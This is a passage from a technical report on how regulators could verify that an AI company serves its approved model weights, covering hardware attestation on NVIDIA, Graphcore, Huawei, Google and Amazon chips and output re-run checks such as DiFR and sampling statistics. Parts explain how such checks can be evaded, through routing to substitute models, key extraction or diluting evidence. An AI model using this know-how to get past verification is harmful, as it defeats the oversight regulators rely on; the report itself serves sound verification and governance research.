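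This convinces the user at the other end of the connection, but it doesn't give a regulator anything to check in a transcript months later. A regulator needs evidence that stays attached to the answer, as in Tsyrulnikov's proposal for signed receipts. The encrypted connection also doesn't show what happened inside the server. If the attested program is a router, it can decrypt the prompt, send it to a smaller model on another machine and return that model's answer. NVIDIA's validated configuration makes this harder by limiting outgoing traffic to a few approved destinations, but the verifier still has to examine the program and its network rules, because a hash match establishes only that the program is the one somebody examined.

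### More than one GPU

GPU confidential computing is no longer limited to a single GPU, though some older policy papers treat it that way. That limit would make it useless for a model with a trillion weights, which takes up about 1,000 GB at 8 bits per weight and so needs at least 13 H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

Intel's service now accepts evidence from up to eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs in one request and returns a result for each GPU and an overall result. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, and says the Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends it to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that this system encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and calls it the first to offer confidential computing at that scale. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the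 system is in production.

Attesting eight GPUs together doesn't by itself protect a calculation that they share. NVIDIA's validated configuration has eight Blackwell GPUs in one server, all in confidential mode, but it uses each in single-GPU mode. When GPUs work together, the verifier also has to consider the equipment that connects them. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a page from the internet standards body IETF, shows that NVIDIA also publishes reference values for network cards and for the switches between GPUs.

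Independent testing lags behind the rack-scale claims, which come from NVIDIA and from press coverage of its products. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could test only one at a time, because confidential computing on their system didn't support several GPUs together.

All of this applies to accelerators with their own TEE. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguish these from accelerators connected to a CPU's TEE, and the distinction matters for some of the TPUs and NPUs in a mixed service.

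### What the vendors promise

Researchers have broken some TEEs, including versions of Intel's and AMD's, and have found flaws in protocols for attested connections, as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports. How much this matters to a verifier depends partly on what the vendors promised.

NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who may control the host's operating system, have physical access to the server, tamper with traffic between the CPU and the GPU, install different firmware or remove the GPU altogether. It excludes attacks that only shut the service down. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to reach the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider such physical attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

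Vendors issue updates to firmware and to the processor's internal code to fix flaws within the threat model. The Trusted Computing Group says attestation helps with recovery, because a verifier can check that a machine has the corrected version before trusting it again. This doesn't help if someone has already extracted a signing key, because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the authorised chip or from an attacker with the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

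These guarantees also don't protect against the manufacturers themselves. CENSUS concluded that Intel could sign a false CPU report that would still pass the certificate checks. It considered this unlikely, and a domestic regulator might well agree, since it can take Intel to court. A state that believes a rival controls Intel and NVIDIA has much less reason to agree.

Excluding physical attacks also suits some verifiers better than others. A cloud customer can reasonably assume that the operator won't dismantle expensive chips to read one customer's data. Under a treaty, the prover may be a state that has thousands of these chips in its own buildings and can accept destroying many of them to extract one key.

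## Attestation on TPUs, NPUs and mixed clusters

NVIDIA's attestation covers only NVIDIA's chips. If the company in the March-and-April example also serves its model from TPUs or Trainium chips, the regulator needs separate evidence for the answers those chips produce. Researchers have designed many TEEs for other accelerators, but few have reached products, and most of those accelerators can't give a verifier a signed report.

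### Fifty-one designs

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 accelerator TEEs from the past decade. The field's first formal design dates from 2018, and 41 of the 51 have appeared since 2022. Thirty protect GPUs, and only one, an academic design called AccShield, protects a TPU. Twelve groups have released their source code.

The designs share the aim of protecting both the task, including the model and the user's data, and the state of the hardware that runs it. They restrict access to the accelerator, encrypt memory and attest the system, though many omit one of these. Of the 51 designs, 42 also depend on a TEE in the host CPU, as NVIDIA's does in practice.

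The designs differ mainly in where they put the component that controls access to the accelerator. In 16 of them, software or firmware on the CPU decides what may reach the accelerator. This can work with existing accelerators, and the operator can update the controller like any other software. Another 31, including the H100, put the controller in the accelerator, on its board, or in extra hardware on the connection to the CPU. The last four divide this control between the CPU and the accelerator.

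The location of the root of trust affects who signs the evidence a verifier receives. If only the CPU has a root of trust, its maker can vouch for the software on the host, but the verifier has no signature from the accelerator. Wang and colleagues list diverting a task to an unexpected or emulated device as one of the attacks a TEE has to prevent.

Attestation is the least developed part. According to Wang and colleagues, 34 of the 44 accelerators used in these studies do not support it, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA have complete mechanisms. The others may lack a root of trust in the hardware, or anyone to vouch for the correct measurements. These gaps could let someone replace a device or run unauthorised code on it. Physical attacks are also underestimated in more than half of the designs.

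### Graphcore's ITX

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 chip in 2020. The GC200 is an intelligence processing unit (IPU), Graphcore's name for its AI accelerators. The prototype was the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing, and it didn't need a TEE in the host CPU.

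The IPU's root of trust is a separate security chip on the same board. At the end of manufacture, this chip generates a secret that gives the device a unique identity. It later sets up the TEE, signs a report about the IPU and the task, and shuts the TEE down when the task ends. Someone with confidential data can check the report before releasing the key that decrypts the data. Circuits on the IPU encrypt and decrypt traffic to and from the host at the full speed of the connection.

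With ITX, Graphcore's compiler decides in advance what every core will do and when data will move. The compiled program therefore defines the whole calculation, which would be very useful for verification. On a GPU, software on the host keeps control while the model runs, so a verifier has to trust that software too.

However, knowing which program ran may not be enough to tell which weights it used. Graphcore's software can load saved weights as a separate stream of data, which ITX encrypts and authenticates. A verifier who knew only the program would then have to trust whoever encrypted the weights to have supplied the right ones.

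Vaswani and colleagues found that ITX slowed standard training tasks by less than 5%. Training with ITX was up to 17 times faster than on a CPU protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and the extra circuits took up less than 1% of the chip. These results are for training, whereas the March-and-April question is about inference.

The prototype also didn't encrypt the links between IPUs. Each IPU has only about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so even a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights would need at least nine IPUs to fit in on-chip memory. The wires between the security chip and the IPU were exposed as well. Vaswani and colleagues thought later chips could fix both problems, but said turning the prototype into a product would take significant work.

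### Attesting a model task by task on Huawei's NPUs

Huawei's researchers wanted the same independence from the host without designing a new chip. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) changes the firmware of an existing NPU, the Ascend 910A. *GUARDAIN*, a later paper by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, develops the design further. Both versions treat everything the cloud provider supplies, except the NPU, as untrusted.

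Attesting which model ran on an NPU is difficult because the host normally controls the NPU. The host's driver copies the model into the NPU's memory and writes a queue of tasks, such as "copy this input" or "multiply these matrices". For each task, the NPU runs a small compiled program called an operator binary. A hostile host could add a task, leave one out or point to the wrong binary. Checking each task separately isn't enough, because the result depends on the order of the tasks.

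GuardAIn uses message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag computed from data and a secret key, and only someone with the key can make or check it. The model's owner and the user each share a key with the NPU, called K_M and K_U respectively. The NPU derives its side of these keys from a root key that Huawei fixes in the chip at manufacture, and it sends its signed firmware version during the exchange.

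Suppose the model needs three binaries, B₁, B₂ and B₃. The check then works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and binaries with K_M and makes a tag for each binary, bᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ). It joins these tags in order and makes a tag for the sequence, S = MAC(K_M, b₁‖b₂‖b₃). The host receives the encrypted model and S, and the user receives S.
2. The host's software chooses the address in NPU memory where each binary will start.
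3. The driver copies the encrypted model to the NPU and writes the tasks into the queue. Each task contains the starting address of its binary.
4. The host sends the list of addresses, A, to the user.
5. The user computes P₁ = MAC(K_U, A) and P₂ = MAC(K_U, S), and sends both to the host.
6. The host asks the NPU to run the model and passes on P₁. The NPU cuts off the host's access to its memory and to the task queue.
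7. The NPU's task scheduler reads the addresses that are actually in the queue and computes their tag. If the tag differs from P₁, the scheduler stops.
8. If it matches, the scheduler starts a checking program on the NPU's own general-purpose cores.
9. The host gives this program P₁, P₂ and A.
10. The program checks P₁, decrypts the binaries and compares each with its tag. It then recomputes S and P₂. If P₂ matches, it decrypts the weights and the model runs.

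The NPU locks the queue in step 6 before checking it in step 7, so the host can't change the tasks after they have passed. When the model finishes, the NPU encrypts the result with K_U before the host can reach it. The user therefore knows that the answer came from the session with that NPU, which the standard GPU report doesn't establish.

The tag S covers only the binaries and their order. The weights are authenticated separately under K_M, so if an owner used the same key and binaries for two models with different weights, both would have the same S. The protocol stops the host from altering the weights, but it doesn't give the user or a regulator a hash of them to compare with the one published in March. As with encrypted weights on GPUs, the owner being inspected holds the key. GuardAIn therefore provides strong evidence when the concern is a dishonest cloud provider, but fairly weak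 evidence when it is a dishonest AI company.

With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the protection slowed inference by 0.91% on a model with 125 million weights and by 0.028% on one with 8 billion. The slowdown is small mainly because the NPU decrypts the model only once and can decrypt the next batch of data while it works on the current one.

These models fit on one NPU, unlike frontier models. The 910A has 32 GB of memory, so even Llama 3 70B, which takes up 73.4 GB at 8 bits per weight, would need at least three NPUs. GuardAIn also serves only one customer at a time and lets the host see the model's structure, although not its weights. Dhar and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Their prototype uses modified firmware, so an ordinary Ascend server may not work this way.

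### Google's TPU 8tx

Google announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026. AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). If that is right, Google's earlier cloud TPUs didn't have this feature.

The timing probably has to do with Google now letting customers install TPUs in their own data centres, as Vahdat (2026) says in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. A company that sends its weights to someone else's data centre has good reason to want hardware protection for them.

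The 8tx combines Google's existing TPU 8t silicon with fifth-generation AMD EPYC host processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* gives the fullest account of how the system protects data. AMD's SEV technology creates a protected environment on the host and extends it to the TPUs. The system checks a TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU works.

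The host's part of this isn't new. AMD's *New EPYC processors deliver record breaking performance and efficiency* (2024) listed "Trusted I/O for Confidential Computing" among this processor family's features. Google has used SEV for years in other confidential services, and its security staff have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor.

Much less information is available on the TPU's part, and TechRadar reports that key security details are still unpublished. A regulator would need to know whether the TPU signs a report with its own key, who issues the certificate for that key, which measurements the report contains, and whether anything measures the weights. The announcements describe a check of each TPU's identity but don't answer these questions. In mid-November, according to Google's documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to its Confidential VMs, so either the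 documentation was out of date or the service wasn't generally available.

AMD's involvement could help a regulator check Google itself, because AMD can vouch independently for the host processor. But if Google alone vouches for the TPU, the regulator still has to trust Google about the chip that does most of the arithmetic. Google markets the 8tx to businesses and governments that want to adapt models using private data, and has not presented it as a way for outsiders to check Gemini.

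### What other vendors offer

Amazon's cloud machines run on the Nitro system, which combines custom hardware with a small hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. AWS (2026) describes the Nitro Security Chip as a hardware root of trust that guards against unauthorised firmware and physical attacks. The hypervisor has no shell or remote login for Amazon's staff to use. AWS also offers NitroTPM, which lets customers prove the integrity of their virtual machines to others.

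AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains that the Nitro system signs evidence about a virtual machine's code and configuration. This is useful when Anthropic is the prover and rents the machine, because Amazon signs the evidence. But the evidence is about the virtual machine, so a verifier would also want separate signed evidence from the Trainium chips attached to it. Rama (2024) reported that Amazon promised its second-generation Trainium chip would support an "end-to-end encrypted flow". Encryption would protect the weights in transit but wouldn't by itself identify them.

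The survey does not list AMD's own accelerators among those with complete attestation. Wang and colleagues say AMD plans to adopt Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into their chips. The survey contains no designs for Trainium, Cerebras or Groq chips.

| Chip | Root of trust | Are the weights measured? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and later | Key in the GPU | Not in the standard GPU report | Commercial |
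| Graphcore GC200 with ITX | Security chip on the board | Authenticated when loaded as encrypted data | Experimental, built in 2020 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A with GuardAIn | Key in the NPU | Checked with the owner's key; no published hash | Research prototype |
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD host processor; TPU's part unpublished | Unpublished | Announced November 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro, for the virtual machine | Nitro evidence covers code and configuration | Encrypted flow promised in 2024 |
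| AMD accelerators | Caliptra planned | No complete attestation in the survey | Planned |
| Cerebras, Groq | No design in the survey | No design in the survey | No design in the survey |

None of these systems, as described, lets an outsider check a frontier model's weights without adding something to the vendor's standard evidence.

### When the cluster is mixed

Suppose the company sends 60% of requests to attested GPUs and 40% to chips without attestation. Flawless GPU evidence would still cover only the first 60%. The regulator would need another kind of check for the remaining answers, even if the company were honest about all of them.

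Even if every chip had attestation, the regulator would need separate certificates, revocation data and reference values for each vendor, and would have to decide how far to trust each one. Each vendor has its own report format, and only people with the right keys can check GuardAIn's tags. A treaty partner might accept NVIDIA's signature and reject Huawei's, or the reverse.

People already complain about this burden on systems with far less variety. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a practitioner who supports the technology, argues that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. Wang and colleagues note that when one CPU and one GPU are attested jointly, the central service can learn sensitive details, such as the accelerator's identity, and the report may not be bound to the user who asked for it.

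Verification is harder when two kinds of chip work on one answer. If an attested GPU runs the first half of a model's layers and an unattested accelerator runs the second half, the GPU's report can be accurate even though the answer came from the wrong weights. If the unattested chip goes first, the GPU receives a list of numbers and can't check which weights produced them. Encrypting the link would stop outsiders from changing the numbers, but it wouldn't show that the other chip calculated them correctly.

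The link between chips needs protection in any case. *TensorTEE* (2024), a design for a CPU and an NPU working together, trusts only the hardware on the chips and treats their external memory and the connection between them as exposed. NVIDIA can encrypt the whole Vera Rubin rack, as VentureBeat describes, because it controls both ends of the links. Chips designed separately may not fit together as well, because CPUs typically encrypt memory in 64-byte blocks, while accelerators work better with blocks of kilobytes or megabytes. Wang and colleagues report that this mismatch can add 40 to 45% to communication overhead.

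One way to handle a mix of accelerators is to put the security outside them. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a design, HETEE, for racks of mixed accelerators. It places a controller with its own root of trust on the connections to the chips, so it can work with CPUs and accelerators that have no TEE. The verifier deals with only one kind of report, but it must accept the controller's evidence about chips that can't sign anything and trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware behind the controller.

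HETEE is one of only eight designs in the survey that aren't limited to one type of accelerator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) listed attestation across heterogeneous devices as an open question, and it is still open.

Standards bodies have dealt with part of the problem. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCIe connection that joins most accelerators to their hosts, has a standard called TDISP that lets a confidential virtual machine take a device into its protected environment. A security manager on the CPU side and another in the device communicate over a protected channel, and a companion standard specifies how to encrypt data sent over PCIe. Intel, AMD and Arm all have designs based on TDISP, so in principle an accelerator that follows the standard could work with all three.

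Those three designs date from 2023, before Reuel and colleagues posed the question. Since then, most of the visible progress has been in products, such as AMD's processors with Trusted I/O. The process AMD describes for how the 8tx admits a TPU resembles TDISP, although TechRadar's report doesn't name a protocol. The IETF page on NVIDIA's reference values may also make NVIDIA's evidence easier to use.

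TDISP covers the connection between a CPU and a device. It doesn't govern the separate networks that join GPUs to GPUs or TPUs to TPUs, and it doesn't require anyone to measure a model's weights. No one seems to have published a test in which one verifier checked the same model across GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips.

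## Re-running samples and comparing outputs

A verifier can take a sample of the prompts and answers that the company has served, re-run the prompts on a trusted copy of the approved model, and compare the new answers with the originals. The company's chips don't have to sign anything, so this method could cover the 40% of requests that the mixed service sent to chips without attestation.

The check has four steps:

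1. The company records every prompt and answer, with the settings it used, and publishes a commitment to the record.
2. The verifier picks entries at random.
3. The company reveals those entries, and the verifier confirms that they match the commitment.
4. The verifier re-runs them on its reference copy and compares the results.

The company has to commit to its log before it learns which entries the verifier will pick. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Their aim is to catch a hacked server that smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, but the check is much the same. They suggest keeping the records in a Merkle tree and signing the hashes with a key held by a trusted logging device. They also assume that the log is complete, which an outsider may be able to confirm only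 with recording equipment on the data centre's network.

Checking an answer is faster than producing it, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

The verifier needs one machine that it trusts. This machine can be slow, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest a GPU with a TEE or even ordinary CPUs. It also needs the model's weights, so Karvonen and colleagues say outsiders can't use their version of the check on closed models. To check Claude or Gemini, a regulator would have to obtain the weights or rely on a checking machine on the company's premises.

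### How many answers to check

Suppose the company sends a fraction p of its requests to the wrong model, and the verifier checks n answers chosen independently at random. Each answer has a probability of 1 − p of being genuine, so the chance that the sample contains at least one substituted answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the provider substitutes another model on 1% of requests and the verifier checks 300 samples, the chance that at least one sample is a substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 460 samples raise it to 99%. The number of samples needed is the same whether the service handles a million requests or a billion, but it grows as substitution becomes rarer. If one request in a thousand is substituted, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance.

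The formula holds only if the verifier recognises every substituted answer it samples. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of success with 300 samples falls from 95% to about 78%. The test may also flag genuine answers by mistake. If it does so for 1% of them, a sample of 300 will contain on average three substituted answers and three false alarms, and the verifier won't be able to tell them apart.

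### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers a computer can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. It therefore rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and the order of the additions can vary. A busy service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the GPU divides up a sum. The order also depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software often picks the kernel that runs fastest on the chip being used. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*,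 ran the same automatic search for kernel settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search gave the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes.

Different chips can also give different results for the same calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), item by item, and added the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 gave 0.0020, but an NVIDIA L40S gave 0.

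Most such differences don't change the output the user sees. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. At temperature zero, the setting with no deliberate randomness, the service picks the token with the highest score. Rounding changes the choice only when the top two scores are closer than the rounding noise. Cooper and colleagues found that the top two were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, changing the type of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063, which changed the chosen token at some of these positions.

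One changed token alters the context for everything after it. Cooper and colleagues ran three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on four sets of problems. For between 31% and 100% of the problems, the output text differed between at least two GPU types, even at temperature zero. Repeated runs on the same GPU differed much less often, in at most about 25% of comparisons, and changes in the batches caused those differences. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs of a fixed model matched token for token.

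A verifier can also mistake an ordinary change in the prompt for hardware noise. The template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' runs spread over two days, the change of date alone could make the output text differ on up to 37.6% of problems. A regulator who re-ran an April prompt in May would have to restore the original date.

### DiFR: scoring each token

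Honest answers can diverge, so the verifier needs a way to score how suspicious a difference is. Karvonen and colleagues published one such method, DiFR (divergence from reference), in November 2025. The verifier feeds the company's answer into the reference model instead of writing its own, and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the company's previous tokens.

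At temperatures above zero, the service picks tokens partly at random, which would normally hide small differences between models. DiFR avoids this by having both sides use the same sampling seed, a number from which software generates its random choices. In the sampling method they studied, the score for token i is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise generated from the seed. The service picks the token with the largest z. If the verifier would have picked t̂ and the company reported t*, the divergence is

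δ = z(t̂) − z(t*).

When the tokens match, the divergence δ is zero. If the verifier's best token scores 12.00 and the company's token scores 11.98, δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the company's token scores 7.00 instead, δ is 5, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens, and flags the service if the average is above a threshold set using honest runs.

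Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 30 billion weights for each token. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, singly or in groups of four, and the serving software vLLM and HuggingFace. The faults they tested included 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, the wrong seed and a slightly higher temperature.

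On the 30-billion model, DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993 after 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A regulator can't afford many false accusations, and the results are weaker on a version of AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%:

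| Tokens scored | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The test needs this many tokens because a 4-bit copy usually chooses the same token as the reference. In these experiments, it did so 92% to 93% of the time, whereas most honest runs matched the reference on at least 97% of tokens.

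These figures are for batches that came entirely from one set-up. If a router diverts 1% of requests, averaging over all the traffic would dilute the evidence a hundredfold, so the verifier has to judge each answer separately. An answer of 300 tokens may be just long enough to identify a 4-bit copy. A much smaller model should be easier to recognise, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this.

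A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The company saves a compressed record of the model's internal numbers as it generates each answer, and the verifier compares it with its own record. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens, and it doesn't need a shared seed. A company that served a cheaper model would also have to run the approved one to produce matching records, which removes the saving. But matching records don't prove that the approved model generated the text, since the company could compute them for an answer written some other way.

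The shared seed is a practical obstacle for the first version because the company has to reveal its sampling method and seeds to the verifier. Sampling at temperature zero doesn't need a seed, so Karvonen and colleagues used that setting to audit five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, two of them from the chip makers Groq and Cerebras. Groq's score was close to that of an honest 16-bit copy. Cerebras's was higher, but its service used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest company could also handle temperature-zero requests more faithfully than the rest.

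### How much variation is legitimate

Rinberg and colleagues calculate how likely an honest service is to produce a given token when the seed is fixed. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve and compute the likelihood directly, which is faster than estimating it by re-running every prompt many times.

The simplest example is a sampling method that lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, then uses the seed to draw a number in that range. Suppose "yes" occupies the range from 0 to 0.60 and "no" occupies the rest. If the number is 0.30, an honest service will answer "yes" even if the probabilities change slightly. If the number is 0.599, either answer is plausible. The verifier centres a bell curve on the drawn number and measures how much of the curve falls within the reported token's range. The calculation that Rinberg and colleagues tested is a similar one for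 the sampling method that DiFR uses.

They ran it on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Only about 2% of tokens were branching points, where noise left more than one choice open. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and with the 30-billion model it gave about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens the worst possible score. They reduced the effect of these errors by also checking whether the token was among the model's top candidates before any randomness was applied.

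Outputs may vary more in a commercial service. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever they diverged. About 5% of the points in the tree were branches, compared with 0.2% when they ran the same test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine. The models differ, but Rinberg and colleagues attribute much of the variation in hosted models to the serving environment. A threshold set in a laboratory could therefore raise too many false alarms in a commercial service.

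For a mixed cluster, the main gap in both papers is the range of hardware tested. Karvonen and colleagues compared two NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the H200. Rinberg and colleagues don't name their GPUs and report no test across different chips. Neither paper has a controlled comparison of NVIDIA with AMD, or of a GPU with a TPU, Trainium chip or NPU. The Groq and Cerebras results come closest to such a comparison, but nobody outside Groq and Cerebras knew for certain what those companies were running.

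### Tests that need only the outputs

A customer or outside auditor usually can't get seeds or internal records. Model equality testing, the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin, needs only two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from the reference. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are, for instance by comparing them character by character. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them, so the result should be near zero.

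The verifier doesn't need to have the weights for this test. In principle, the regulator could save answers during the March evaluation and compare them with answers from the public service in April.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a rank-based test, which another group published in 2025. For each prompt, the verifier takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from its own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by probability. If the service is running the same model, every rank should be equally common. Its developers found that the test couldn't reliably distinguish an 8-bit version of a model from the original.

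Routing makes these tests much weaker. If a company diverts only a tenth of requests, the statistical distance falls tenfold. The number of samples needed typically rises with the square of that reduction, so an auditor might need about a hundred times as many. An auditor can use DiFR to examine a single diverted answer, but only with the company's cooperation.

### Inferring the hardware from the answers

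Differences between chips are consistent enough to identify the chip. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise a service's hardware and software from its text alone. They used prompts where small numerical changes are likely to change the output, such as yes-or-no questions on which the model is nearly undecided. Their 30 set-ups combined four kinds of serving software, six implementations of attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) and three NVIDIA GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4).

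At temperature zero, 113 prompts were enough for the classifiers to identify every component correctly. With random sampling, they got the GPU right 78% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% for guessing. Text may also be a fairly insensitive measure, because token probabilities can shift without changing any token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures those probabilities instead, and warns that they might reveal a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

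This could help a verifier check a company's statement about which chip produced an answer, and so which reference to compare the answer with. But whoever uses the classifiers must already know the model and system prompt, and the classifiers need examples from every combination of hardware and software that might be in use. Wimbauer and colleagues say this is infeasible for proprietary services such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

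### Making re-runs match exactly

If honest re-runs always matched, the verifier could flag any difference and wouldn't need a threshold. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a scheme that works this way, in which independent parties re-run a calculation and compare the results bit by bit. A single differing bit would make an honest party look dishonest, so the scheme depends on removing all variation between honest runs.

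Exact re-runs are possible on one type of GPU with fixed software. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published kernels in 2025 that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Cooper and colleagues estimate that this reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that such kernels also take a lot of engineering and proposes keeping the fast kernels. The service generates tokens with them, periodically replays the tokens with a fixed order of addition, and rolls back if the results differ. Only requests that need exact results then have to take the extra time.

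Those methods don't make two types of GPU produce identical results. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, does this for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. It fixes the order of every addition and uses only operations that follow a common standard. The linear layers gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. In full runs, the text matched across all three GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because of an attention kernel they hadn't fixed.

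ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the previous best method for getting matching results from different GPUs. However, it can't use tensor cores, the units that give data-centre GPUs most of their speed, because their arithmetic is undocumented and varies between generations. Without them, the L40S was faster than the more powerful H100 on most layers, so a company that used ReproFuse on a large fleet of H100s would lose much of the performance it paid for.

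Hawkeye has the verifier do the extra work instead. Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's tensor cores round and add, then wrote software that imitates them on a CPU. The software exactly reproduced 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplications for three generations of GPU. The company can keep its usual kernels, and the verifier needs to know only which GPU the company used. However, the software is slow, and Badash and colleagues tested it only on multiplications from NVIDIA's chips, not on whole models.

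### Chips from different makers

The best comparison across makers is *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), which tested the same models on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. With Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 10% of the logits were identical, and only 16% of the complete answers matched. The two makers' matrix instructions add products in different ways, and ordinary software settings can't change that. When Fuadi and colleagues made both chips add the products in a single matrix multiplication one by one, the results agreed exactly, but no service would run a whole model that way.

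Most answers differed, but the underlying probabilities were nearly the same, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of about 0.0002. This suggests that moving the same model from NVIDIA to AMD chips would fail a test for identical text but might well pass one that allowed for small differences in probability. Fuadi and colleagues didn't try to detect a substituted model, so nobody has shown that the looser test would still catch a 4-bit copy running on the other maker's chips.

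There is less evidence on TPUs. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares TPUs, GPUs and CPUs and reports that the same seed can lead to different top predictions. But the model is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

| Chips | Published comparison of one language model's outputs | Published test of catching a substitution |
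|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H200 | Karvonen and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100 | Cooper and colleagues | None found |
| NVIDIA A100 and AMD MI210 | Fuadi and colleagues | None found |
| GPU and TPU | None found | None found |
| GPU and Trainium or NPU | None found | None found |

### Tolerance and missed substitutions

DiFR's results for the 30-billion-parameter model show that a small increase in tolerance can hide a substitution. An honest run on an A100, checked against an H200, had an average divergence of 0.02, the same as an H200 run with an 8-bit cache. An honest run with HuggingFace's software averaged 0.06, more than the 4-bit copy's 0.05.

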